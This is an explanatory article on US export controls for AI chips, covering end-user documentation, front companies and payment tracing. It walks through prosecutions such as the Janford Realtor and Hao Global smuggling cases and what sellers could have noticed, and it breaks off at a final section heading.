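# Shell companies and unidentified end users in export controls on computing hardware

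## What export controls need to know about a buyer

Export controls are laws that restrict the sale of certain goods to particular countries, organisations or uses abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on advanced computing chips and the servers built around them. Whether a seller needs a government licence under the agency's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) depends in large part on the end user, the person or organisation that finally receives and uses the hardware.

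Often the seller has only the buyer's word for who the end user is. A server may pass through a distributor, a reseller, a freight company and a warehouse before anyone switches it on, and a buyer acting for a prohibited user has reason to lie. When controlled goods go to a user, place or use other than the one declared or permitted, it is usually called diversion. Most of the evidence on diverted AI hardware concerns Nvidia chips bound for China.

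### The hardware and the rules

BIS introduced its main controls on AI chips in October 2022, aimed mainly at China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The controls cover chips above certain performance thresholds, including Nvidia's H100 and H200, under classification number 3A090, and complete computers containing such chips under 4A090. BIS's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities* also lists entries ending in ".z", for products that are classified in another category, such as encryption equipment, but reach the same performance.

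According to Morrison Foerster, whether a sale needs a licence generally depends on the item's classification, then on its destination, end user and end use. Classification alone is not enough, because the same server could forecast the weather in Hamburg or do weapons research in Chengdu. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) expresses concern about AI models that support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage.

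If export controls depended only on destination, a Chinese company could avoid them by taking delivery at a subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS closed this gap, on paper, on 17 November 2023. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, an account of the rule by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists the change among the measures against circumvention. Since then, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates, a seller needs a licence to supply any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. This applies wherever the company takes delivery, so the seller has to know where the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters as well as where the goods are going.

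The scope has changed several times since. A January 2025 rule would have required licences almost worldwide, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Some sellers then asked whether the 2023 headquarters requirement still applied, and BIS confirmed a year later that it did. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and weaker chips bound for China or Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), most sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have needed a licence too. The shipments behind the 2025 criminal cases took place before that last change, when a sale to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent generally needed no licence.

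### Why the rules do not stop at the border

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export is ordinarily a shipment out of the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016), a re-export is a shipment of the same goods from one foreign country to another. Stops on the way do not count, so servers sent from Malaysia to China through Singapore are a re-export to China. Under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), a change of end user or end use within one foreign country is an in-country transfer, which may also need a licence. Morrison Foerster report that in January 2026 a European company paid $1.5 million to settle with BIS over such a transfer. Its subsidiary in China had passed chipmaking items to a factory on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations to which exports need a licence that the agency usually refuses.

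American export rules still apply after an American seller can no longer track the goods. US agencies say that "the law follows the goods", a phrase quoted in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). A foreign reseller that breaks the rules is liable. The Bureau of Industry and Security can fine it without anyone else's help, while a criminal case needs an indictment and usually an extradition. Nvidia or the server builder is not responsible for what a reseller does later unless it had "knowledge", in the legal sense, that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Once a foreign company owns the hardware, tracing it may require access to that company's books and premises, and Avellar and Grunewald think this may be impractical without formal cooperation from the government there.

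Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the chip controls assume an ability to verify the end user after the sale that they do not provide. That is a little too strong, since BIS does check recipients abroad. But an inspector can confirm that the right chips are in the right building only if an earlier record shows which chips should be there.

### The documents of one order

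In a hypothetical lawful order, a server builder in California sells forty servers to a Dutch reseller, which is buying them for a data-centre operator near Frankfurt. None of the companies involved has a parent company in China or another embargoed country, and the operator rents no computing capacity to companies that do, so the sale needs no licence.

BIS (2000) defines the roles for licence applications, and the same terms fit here. The Dutch firm is the purchaser. A consignee is a party that the shipping papers list as receiving the goods. The freight company that collects the crates at Frankfurt airport and delivers them is the intermediate consignee. The data-centre operator is the ultimate consignee, because delivery ends there, and the end user, because it will run the machines. One company can hold several of these roles, but a freight forwarder can never be the ultimate consignee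 or the end user.

| Stage | Document | Who holds it | Does it identify the end user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Purchase order | Buyer and seller | Only if the buyer chooses to include it |
| Before shipping | End-user statement, if the seller asks for one | Seller; BIS too, if it supports a licence application | Yes, on the signer's word |
| Billing | Commercial invoice | Seller and buyer | It may give the ultimate consignee instead |
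| Export | Electronic export filing | US government; the filer keeps supporting papers | Only if the end user is also the declared recipient |
| Transport | Air waybill or bill of lading | Carrier, shipper and recipient | Only if the end user takes delivery |
| Installation | Receiving report and inventory log | Warehouse and data centre | Yes, if the goods get there and the log is honest |

The Dutch reseller could leave its customer's name out of the purchase order. If the builder wants the name, it can ask for an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the servers, where and for what. Under the regulations, BIS may require such a statement from the purchaser or the ultimate consignee for a licence application. This order involves no application, so the builder has to ask on its own initiative. Signers of BIS's standard form acknowledge, in the text that CustomsMobile reproduces,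 that the form does not authorise them to send the goods on, even if they have written that they plan to.

Under BIS's clearance rules, the exporter ordinarily decides whether a sale needs a licence, qualifies for an exception or can go out under the code NLR ("no license required"). No official countersigns the decision. If the foreign buyer accepts this responsibility in writing, its agent in the United States becomes the exporter for the purposes of the EAR and makes the decision instead.

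The exporter or an agent next files Electronic Export Information (EEI) in a government database. The filing lists the names and addresses of the parties, the description, quantity and value of the goods, and the licence code. Controlled goods worth more than $2,500 generally need a filing, and goods under a licence need one at any value. The Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations* (2026) set the deadline at two hours before departure for air freight and twenty-four hours before loading for sea freight. A carrier may not load the cargo without proof of filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can see the filing, but the public cannot.

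This is the only document in the order that the government routinely receives, so its definitions matter. The ultimate consignee is whoever finally receives the shipment "as known at the time of export", in this case the operator near Frankfurt. If the Dutch reseller had instead asked for delivery to its own warehouse without disclosing its German customer, the reseller would appear as the ultimate consignee, and the Californian builder would have filed in good faith. Filers are responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, but they may reasonably rely on what other parties tell them. Even the "country of ultimate destination" can be just the country where the goods will be stored.

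The invoice must show the classification number and a standard warning against resale or transfer to anyone else without US approval or other legal authority. The warning notifies the buyer of the restriction but gives the seller no information about what the buyer does next. The airline issues the air waybill (the equivalent of a bill of lading for sea freight) on the shipper's instructions. If the sale needed a licence, BIS would require the waybill to be consistent with it, and the airline could deliver only in a country of one of the parties on the licence. This sale needs no licence, so there is none to check the waybill against.

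When the freight company delivers the crates in Frankfurt, the operator's staff log the serial numbers as they install the servers. These logs are the closest thing to proof of who has the machines, but a private company abroad holds them. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general American record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs, although data centres in one BIS pre-approval programme must keep them and report twice a year. BIS officers can demand records from exporters, consignees and end users, but they have to know whom to ask. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks used alone as having low effectiveness, because people can forge papers and hide behind obscure company structures. They expect such checks to work mainly against evaders of low or moderate skill.

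### Sales that no official looks at first

If the Dutch reseller were in Texas instead, its purchase from the Californian builder would be a domestic sale. An export filing is due only when goods leave the country, so the sale would not require one, and the builder's records might show no buyer beyond the Texan firm. If that firm later shipped the servers abroad, it would have to report the export. Under Census Bureau rules, the filing lists the US buyer, rather than the manufacturer, as the American party to the export.

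The control then depends on the Texan firm's honesty. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network accused of shipping, or trying to ship, at least $160 million worth of AI chips to Hong Kong and mainland China. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the network allegedly used straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for somebody else, to make it look as if the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at American warehouses allegedly relabelled the goods with a fictitious brand and classified them as "adapters" or similar items. One defendant has pleaded guilty.

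The Frankfurt order produced a filing but little extra scrutiny. BIS received no application, so no official had to assess the data-centre operator before the servers left. Officers may search, detain or stop any shipment, and the Census Bureau says the filing system helps identify suspicious ones before they leave. For air freight, officers may have two hours to do this, and a real company with a plausible German address would give them little reason for suspicion.

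### Three ways to lose the end user

The end user can be missing from these records in three situations, and a check that works in one may be useless in another.

A front company, which poses as the buyer to hide the party it is buying for, may name an end user that does not exist or has no part in the deal. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people over Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had no legitimate role in the chip industry, according to Morrison Foerster. The defendants allegedly used it to buy chips for China and drew up fake contracts to suggest that the end users were in Malaysia and Thailand. A careful seller may be able to detect this kind of deception because the claim is already false when the buyer makes it. The seller can call the supposed customer or check whether it has a building with enough power to run the servers.

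A pass-through buyer, a real company that takes delivery under its own name and then sends the hardware to someone else, is harder to catch. Its address is right and the servers arrive. Every document in the Frankfurt order, including the receiving report, would look the same if the operator sent the machines elsewhere a month later. A 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro alleges a deception after delivery. In Avellar and Grunewald's account, the equipment had already gone to China, and non-working replicas took its place for an inspection. Questions before the sale would have to uncover an intention that the buyer is hiding or may not yet have formed. Otherwise, the evidence appears only after delivery.

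In other cases the export papers name no end user, only the first buyer or a freight company. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over ALX Solutions, a Californian company founded twenty days after BIS began to require licences for the chips in question. The company allegedly shipped chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia and listed those forwarders as the ultimate consignees. BIS's definition of an ultimate consignee excludes freight forwarders, so anyone who knew the listed companies' business could have seen that the entry was wrong, but not who the customer was. To find the customer, an investigator has to identify the next recipient from bank transfers, shipping data or the forwarder's files, and then perhaps another one after that.

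## Front companies and invented end users

A seller with doubts about a new customer will want to know whether the company exists, what it does, whom it is buying for and where the goods will go. Someone who runs a front company can prepare answers to all of these questions in advance, and even weak answers can pass if the seller only checks them against one another.

| Part of the pretence | What it seems to establish | What a closer check may find |
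|---|---|---|
| Company registration | The buyer exists and is not on the Entity List | The company is new, or its owners have never worked in computing |
| Stated business | The buyer has a use for the hardware | It has no staff, customers or completed deals |
| Contract with a customer | Somebody has ordered what the buyer is buying | The customer has never heard of the order |
| Named end user | A lawful user will run the machines | The user does not exist or has no part in the deal |
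| Delivery address | The goods are going where the contract says | The address belongs to a freight company, or the site has too little power |

A front company's registration is often genuine, because almost anyone can register a company. A new company also passes software that checks names against the Entity List, because BIS has not had time to list it. The business it claims to run is harder to fake. A website can be built in an afternoon, but a real data-centre company has engineers, an electricity contract and customers who can vouch for it, and these take years to accumulate.

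The buyer usually supplies the contract, the end user's name and the delivery address. If one person wrote all three, they count as one piece of evidence, even when they agree. A check is much stronger when it relies on something the buyer did not supply, such as a phone number the seller found independently.

A seller who asks questions may still get answers from an impostor. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that a broker answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

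Basic checks would expose some invented end users. In February 2025, police in Singapore arrested nine people over servers diverted to China, and prosecutors charged three of them. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reports that the scheme's false end user was Luxuriate Your Life Pte Ltd, a shell company (a registered company with little or no business of its own).

### Janford Realtor

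Janford Realtor, the Florida company at the centre of the November 2025 charges, had a very weak pretence for buying AI chips, but prosecutors say it worked twice. Hon Ning Ho, a US citizen in Tampa, and Cham Li, a Chinese national in California, owned and controlled the company, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Despite its name, the company never took part in a property transaction. Prosecutors allege that Ho, Li and two other men used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand, in a conspiracy that began in September 2023.

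*Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) summarises the indictment as alleging that Ho, Li and Jing Chen, a Chinese student in Tampa, first looked for people in China who wanted the chips and then placed orders through Janford and another American company. If that is right, the men knew who the hardware was for when they ordered it, and the paperwork served to hide this from others.

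Brian Raymond, of Huntsville, Alabama, allegedly supplied chips to the scheme. He was the chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia hardware. Janford paid the distributor nearly $2 million, according to techyes' *Nvidia china smuggling ai chips h200*. That is about half of the $3.89 million the Justice Department says the conspirators received in wire transfers from China. SFist's *East Bay man at center of alleged scheme to smuggle Nvidia supercomputers* (2025) traces the money to two unnamed Chinese companies registered in Hong Kong.

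Prosecutors count four exports. The first two sent 400 Nvidia A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 is an older chip that also needs a licence for China. Law enforcement stopped the other two exports, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and fifty separate H200s. The government is now seeking forfeiture of the H200s. None of the defendants applied for a licence. Instead, prosecutors say, they lied about the destination, naming countries for which exporters generally needed no licence at the time.

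Agents arrested all four men in November 2025. Ho faces the most charges, including four counts of breaking the export-control statute and nine of money laundering. Raymond faces two export counts and seven of money laundering. Each export count carries up to twenty years in prison. *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 8 December 2026) reports that one of the two Tampa defendants has since pleaded guilty to federal export violations. News reports so far record no other plea and no sentence.

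### What a supplier could have seen

Press accounts disagree about who led the operation. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* names Raymond, while Wired, as relayed by SFist, names Ho. If Raymond knew where the chips were going, as prosecutors allege, better warning signs would have made no difference, because the person who was supposed to act on them was part of the scheme. Nvidia would have had to notice the problem indirectly, through its distributor's sales.

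But the indictment also describes purchases from at least one other American vendor. An honest vendor in that position could have noticed a good deal:

- **The buyer's trade.** A property company was ordering chips made for data centres. Asking for one completed property deal, or one computing customer, would have been enough to raise doubts.
- **The people in charge.** Ho was the company's registered agent and Li a manager, according to techyes, so a seller could have looked both of them up and asked what computing business they had run before.
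- **The quantity.** An A100 draws up to about 400 watts. Running 400 of them takes as much as 160 kilowatts, before cooling, which is far more than an estate agent's office would have available.
- **The destination.** A vendor that shipped the goods abroad, or saw the export papers, would have known that they were going to Southeast Asia. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, asked the obvious question after the arrests, as FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports: what was a Tampa realty company doing sending chips to Malaysia and Thailand?
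- **The recipients.** Prosecutors describe the firms that received the goods in those countries as fronts as well. A vendor could have tried to reach them without going through Janford.
- **The pattern of orders.** The purchases went from A100s to H100 supercomputers and H200s, although the buyer had no visible use for any of them.

Under American export rules, a sign of possible diversion is a red flag that obliges the seller to inquire before going ahead. Here the first item on the list should have been enough to prompt an inquiry. It is less clear how useful the other items would have been to any one vendor, since a company that sold a few dozen chips for delivery in Florida might have seen neither the total nor the foreign addresses. No vendor could have learned of the customers in China from the order alone. Janford's bank was better placed than the vendors to notice money arriving from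 abroad.

The general lesson of this case is to compare an order with the buyer's means of using it. A front company with a more plausible name would still have to explain where it planned to get 160 kilowatts of power. A realty company is a poor disguise for a hardware buyer, so a seller who learns from the case only to look out for odd company names will catch only careless buyers.

### The order for 750 servers

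A careful company stopped a much larger alleged scheme. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Tommy Shad English, of Atlanta, ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. About 600 allegedly contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. Authorities accuse English and two partners, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, of faking end-user certifications and routing orders through sham buyers in Thailand. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes the manufacturer as Californian.

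The alleged plan covered most of the rows in the table above, with a buyer in a country that did not require a licence, a named user and documents to support both. According to the court records, the men used a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership" to follow purchase orders, compare prices in China and work out how to persuade compliance teams that the users were in Thailand. When Kelly remarked that another company had a convincing website, with pitch decks and financial records, English allegedly replied that he had faked such things weeks earlier.

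One company's compliance controls stopped the sale, but Gerut does not identify the check that caught it. The size of the order may have helped. It was worth $170 million, more than forty times the money wired to the alleged Janford conspirators, and a seller has more reason to scrutinize a new customer who wants 750 servers than one who wants a few boxes of chips. A Thai company that could use that many servers should also be easy to find, since it would need a large data centre.

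After the refusal, the group allegedly tried to order another 500 servers, but that deal failed too. In March 2024, five months after the first order, Kelly sent Zheng what looked like a draft pitch for new partners, allegedly asking for people who could find buyers, or who could find customers in China to act as a front company. Zheng answered within half an hour: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Zheng worried that the wording would attract the US government's attention. Kelly replied that other people had already seen it.

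When one seller turns down a suspicious buyer, the next seller won't know unless someone tells them. Nvidia told Gerut that its due diligence has led to prosecutions, so some reporting does happen. In this case, though, the arrests came almost two and a half years after the first order.

The messages are strong evidence of what the men intended, if they are authentic, but a seller would never have seen them. Investigators can obtain private chats after the fact, while a compliance officer has to decide from the order documents, a few phone calls and public information. The deception is easier to recognize after reading the chat, though as far as the court records show, no seller in this case was deceived.

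Authorities arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. As of mid-May, Zheng was in custody without bail and the government had until June to decide on formal charges. The allegations against all three remain unproven.

### Buyers with a real business

According to prosecutors, Janford and the Thai buyers had no real business. Two Chinese cases involve companies with real products and staff, which would have passed most of the checks that Janford should have failed.

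Sugon, a Chinese computer maker, lost access to Nvidia's chips when the United States barred sales to it for supplying the Chinese military. Some of Sugon's former executives then founded Nettrix. Within six months, Nettrix was one of China's largest makers of AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*, which relays a New York Times investigation. Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft did business with Nettrix without breaking American law.

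The reported facts connect Nettrix to Sugon through their people but do not establish that Nettrix was buying for Sugon, so the headline goes too far in calling Nettrix a front company. The episode does show that a listing can remove a company from the market while leaving its expertise and much of its demand in place. A seller could have checked Nettrix's registration, factory and customers and found them all in order. The relevant fact was where its founders had worked before, and that alone did not make a sale illegal.

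This way around a ban works much better against a list of names than against a rule that covers a whole country. Since October 2022, any Chinese company, new or old, has needed a licence for an H100, whoever founded it. That is probably one reason the false buyers in the recent American cases were in places like Florida and Thailand. Names still matter for equipment that BIS restricts only for particular Chinese companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants Congress to replace such restrictions with countrywide ones for the most important chipmaking tools.

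The second case involved Taiwan's TSMC, a foundry, or company that manufactures chips to its customers' designs. Huawei had been under a strict American export ban since 2020, but in October 2024 researchers found that TSMC had made the compute die for Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. The compute die is the piece of silicon that does the main calculations. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC had produced nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which ordered them as its own products and then diverted them to Huawei.

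The same committee cites an estimate by US officials that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. A processor may contain more than one die, and some dies are faulty. At two dies per processor, and ignoring the faulty ones, the three million dies ordered would supply about 1.5 million processors, or more than seven years of production at that rate. This one hidden customer's orders involved far more computing power than the 400 A100s in the Janford case.

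A chip designer has an obvious reason to order chips, so Sophgo's stated business would not have made TSMC suspicious, and no invented contract was needed. The false part was the claim that the dies were for Sophgo. A foundry has one advantage over a server seller because it receives the customer's design. In principle, its engineers can compare a new design with earlier ones from a banned customer and ask whether the new customer sells anything that could use so many dies. The researchers made their discovery from a processor that Huawei had already built.

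TSMC has since faced a possible penalty of $1 billion and has cut ties with other customers over similar concerns. BIS issued a rule on foundries' customer checks in January 2025.

### The cost of a new company

Registering a limited liability company in an American state usually takes days and costs at most a few hundred dollars. ALX Solutions, a Californian company, was founded within three weeks of the rule it is accused of breaking. Nettrix took longer because it had to build servers, but still needed only half a year.

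Investigations are much slower. David Rybicki, a white-collar lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most take years to develop. Agents made their arrests in the Janford case 26 months after the alleged conspiracy began and ten months after the 400 A100s had left. Zheng, Kelly and English had allegedly been working together for 34 months. Investigators cannot start before they have a lead, and they may hold off on arrests to gather evidence, so not all of this time is delay. In the Janford case, they acted early enough to stop half of the shipments.

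BIS can add a company to the Entity List without a trial, but it must first find the company and establish what it has been doing, and the listing affects only later sales. If the company's only asset is a name that nobody has flagged yet, its owners lose little when BIS lists it. They can register another company while BIS is still collecting evidence on the first.

More staff would help with this, up to a point. Congress has approved an extra $44 million for BIS to combat illicit exports. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Trump administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, which Gerut reports would double the workforce devoted to export controls. But smugglers could still register new companies faster than twice as many investigators could trace them. The larger workforce would have a better chance of finding things that, unlike a shell company, a smuggler cannot replace for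 a few hundred dollars.

A front company needs a willing supplier, money for the hardware, and people who will put their names on the documents. The defendants in Tampa face up to twenty years in prison on each export count, and whoever paid for the fifty H200s that the government wants to keep would lose that money. Prosecution therefore does more damage to a smuggling network than listing its latest company, though it takes longer.

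The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that penalties are too light to deter violations, and that many companies treat them as a cost of doing business. This argument is more convincing for large exporters, whose civil penalties are capped by law, than for the people behind a front company. Four men who already risk decades in prison would probably not have behaved differently under a higher maximum. Increasing the chance of getting caught seems a better approach, and the committee notes that criminal violations are hard to prove and that enforcement lacks resources.

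Tom's Hardware suggests instead letting only approved buyers purchase the chips. Front companies would then lose the advantage of being unknown, because a new company would have to show that it was real before its first order. This would burden honest start-ups, which also have short histories and few references, and the officials who would have to assess them.

The licence requirement of November 2026 partly does this for Malaysia and Thailand, the two countries on Janford's route. According to EconoTimes, it exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. Janford was registered in Florida, and depending on how BIS applies the exemption, an American front company could become more useful than a Thai one.

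## Cash sales and payments by third parties

A front company with no business of its own has to get the money for the hardware from someone else. Tracing that money can lead an investigator to the real buyer even when the contract and the delivery address are false. Payment is also harder to fake than paperwork, because a seller fooled by a forged contract will still notice if nobody pays.

When a buyer pays by ordinary bank transfer, the seller learns the name on the paying account, the bank and usually the country. The buyer's bank knows more, because it had to identify the customer when it opened the account and can see the customer's other payments. For transfers of $3,000 or more, American rules require the buyer's bank to pass the payer's name, address and account number to the next bank in the chain. An investigator with a subpoena can trace the payment from the seller's account to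 the buyer's and see who put money into the buyer's account.

Investigators can't trace cash through bank records to the person who handed it over. If a third party pays through a bank, the records lead to someone other than the buyer on the invoice. Payments that cross borders take longer to trace. Suppose a company in Shenzhen pays a company in Bangkok, which then pays a company in Texas. The Texan company's bank sees money from Bangkok, but the records of the first transfer are in Thailand and China, and American investigators usually need a foreign government's help to get them.

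### Why BIS treats cash as a warning sign

BIS's list of red flags includes a customer who is willing to pay cash for a very expensive item when the sale would normally call for financing. In business, "paying cash" can also mean paying the full price at once by wire. Since BIS contrasts cash with financing, it makes sense to read the warning as covering both physical cash and full payment by wire.

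A company that buys servers for its own data centre earns the cost back over several years, so it often borrows, leases the machines or asks for time to pay. A lender would first want to see its accounts, site and customers. A buyer that pays everything up front avoids this scrutiny. If it also has no visible income, someone else is probably providing the money.

Prepayment alone is weak evidence. Sellers often demand it from new customers, and a start-up may have just raised the money from investors. Prepayment is more informative when the seller compares the sum with the buyer's size.

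### Single cards and server orders

Small cash purchases are easy to make. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia launched at $1,599, is powerful enough that the United States has restricted its export to China since November 2023. Anyone can buy one in a shop with cash, and the shop has no particular reason to ask for a name.

The evidence for this trade comes mostly from journalism. Reuters reported in 2023 that traders in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market were offering single A100s, and in 2024 the Wall Street Journal described a student who took six Nvidia chips from Singapore to China in his luggage. These reports are good evidence that a small-scale trade exists, but they give little information about how the first buyer paid, and nobody has a reliable count of cash purchases.

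Server orders are too large to pay for in banknotes. The first order in the Houston case below cost $10.8 million, which would weigh about 108 kilograms in hundred-dollar bills. The order could also have contained 480 chips, the same number that eighty students would carry if each took six.

The evidence for payment by wire is much stronger than for cash, and includes dates, amounts and a guilty plea. Prosecutors also cite wires in the Janford case. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that they cite $176 million in wires in the case against the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian reseller. The published charges in these cases do not describe any server order paid for in cash.

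### Hao Global's orders

Alan Hao Hsu owned Hao Global, the Houston-area company at the centre of Operation Gatekeeper. US attorney Nicholas Ganjei told reporters that it was a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025). According to Hsu's plea agreement, as reported by The Wire China, he agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips for about $160 million from Lenovo, which sells data-centre equipment. Two unnamed Chinese companies paid Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan.

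Dennis writes that the scheme "moved" $160 million in chips, but that figure includes attempted exports. In *Criminal Complaint*, BIS agent O'Neill (2025) puts Hao Global's actual purchases at $60 million or more. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, reports in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* that over $50 million of the funding came in wires that originated in China.

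In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight chips, so the price was about $22,500 a chip if the boards were full. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November, a logistics company collected the goods in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

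The order named an American end user, so it looked like a domestic sale. Lenovo told The Wire China that it had treated the order as domestic and that the customer had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

**January and February 2025.** Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards containing 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time he named a Thai AI company as the end user. Hsu and Lenovo split the order into three transactions, the first for 32 baseboards, which BIS agents detained in Atlanta when Hsu tried to export them. The shipping information was incorrect and misclassified the goods, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to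 send AI chips to China*.

Hao Global kept obtaining chips after the detention. On 14 March 2025 it scheduled another pickup at the same supplier's distribution centre, and the chips reached a New York warehouse the next day. The ring had begun to use warehouses around New York City, where workers covered Nvidia's labels and barcodes with stickers for "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not seem to exist. Prosecutors say Fanyue Gong, the owner of a small technology company in Brooklyn, hired and directed the workers.

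According to O'Neill, one worker told agents that Gong paid him "in cash and/or by check" for a few days of putting on stickers. CyberScoop mentions only cash. The chips were paid for by wire transfer.

The export filings listed the goods as adapters that required no licence and left the classification blank. They listed an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the destination and a Colorado company as the American party to the export. When agents visited the company's address, they found a co-working space where nobody knew the company. They also could not identify a valid bank account or any business activity. Yet an invoice listed the company as the seller of 23 "Sandkyan" adapter groups to the Hong Kong logistics company.

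A company without a bank account is unlikely to have received payment for a pallet of electronics. Anyone who compared the invoice with the payments could have seen that the sale was probably fictitious. But officers who check export filings don't normally see bank records, and banks don't see the filings.

On 10 May agents received information about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later an undercover agent watched the goods being relabelled, and on 13 May BIS detained them. Agents recovered more than $30 million worth of hardware there. Some of it came from a Massachusetts retailer, so Hao Global was not the ring's only source.

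The smugglers apparently thought that someone had stolen the chips. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), another BIS agent's affidavit, a person linked to the Hong Kong company offered $1 million for their release if a team could inspect them first. The Wire China reports that an affiliate wired the money to a government-controlled account after the inspection. Intermediaries had obscured who was paying for the chips when Hao Global bought them, but investigators learned from the ransom who wanted them back.

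### Who could have followed the money

The payments in the court documents imply roughly this division of knowledge:

| Who | What it could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | An American customer paying for its own order | Where the customer got the money |
| Hao Global's bank | Money arriving from Asia and leaving for Lenovo | Which goods it paid for and where they went |
| Banks of the intermediaries in Southeast Asia | Money from China going on to Texas | The order placed with Lenovo |
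| US export officials | Filings for "adapters" | Any of the payments |

Sellers often check that the name on the payment matches the name on the invoice. In March 2023 the Commerce, Treasury and Justice departments jointly described payment from a country or business not named on the end-user statement as a sign of evasion. That check would probably not have helped Lenovo, because the third parties paid Hao Global, which then paid Lenovo. To detect the third-party funding, Lenovo would have had to ask how Hao Global could afford the order.

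Suppliers that sell on credit routinely ask for accounts and bank references, and a company with almost no assets would have had trouble producing them for a $10.8 million purchase. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked in The Wire China whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence. On the known facts it probably should have, although Lenovo describes its compliance programme as rigorous and says it has cooperated fully with the authorities.

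Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advises companies to identify the end user even when they sell to an American firm, and to consider requesting a certificate. Hsu would presumably have named the same false end user on a certificate as he did to the compliance team. A source of funds is harder to fake, at least if the seller contacts the bank directly.

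Hao Global's bank had the most information about the payments. It could see $1.5 million arrive from a Hong Kong logistics company and the same sum go to a computer maker two days later, and it could see that Hao Global had little other business. But the incoming transfer identified only Fortune Global. The Wire China linked that company to a Shenzhen firm, Shengda, through a website registration and another company's filings.

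### What happened to the defendants

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Hsu faces up to ten years in prison for smuggling and another five on the export charge, but he has agreed to cooperate and may get a shorter sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The company faces probation and a fine of up to twice the gross gain. The court set sentencing for 18 February 2026, and no report of a sentence has appeared since.

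Gong is charged with conspiracy to smuggle, which carries up to ten years in prison. Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia company owned by a Beijing IT firm, faces up to twenty years for conspiracy to violate the export-control statute. Prosecutors allege that Yuan helped organise the inspection before the ransom and discussed lying to officials about the ultimate customer. Both men have pleaded not guilty.

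Their trial was due to start on 15 June 2026, but Judge Kenneth Hoyt postponed it without setting a new date, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The press has not reported one since. On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. The defence wanted records of the White House's deliberations, and Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand them over. He then withdrew the demand, Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports. Prosecutors argue that the change of policy is no defence, because nobody had a licence for these chips in 2025.

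### Reports to the Treasury

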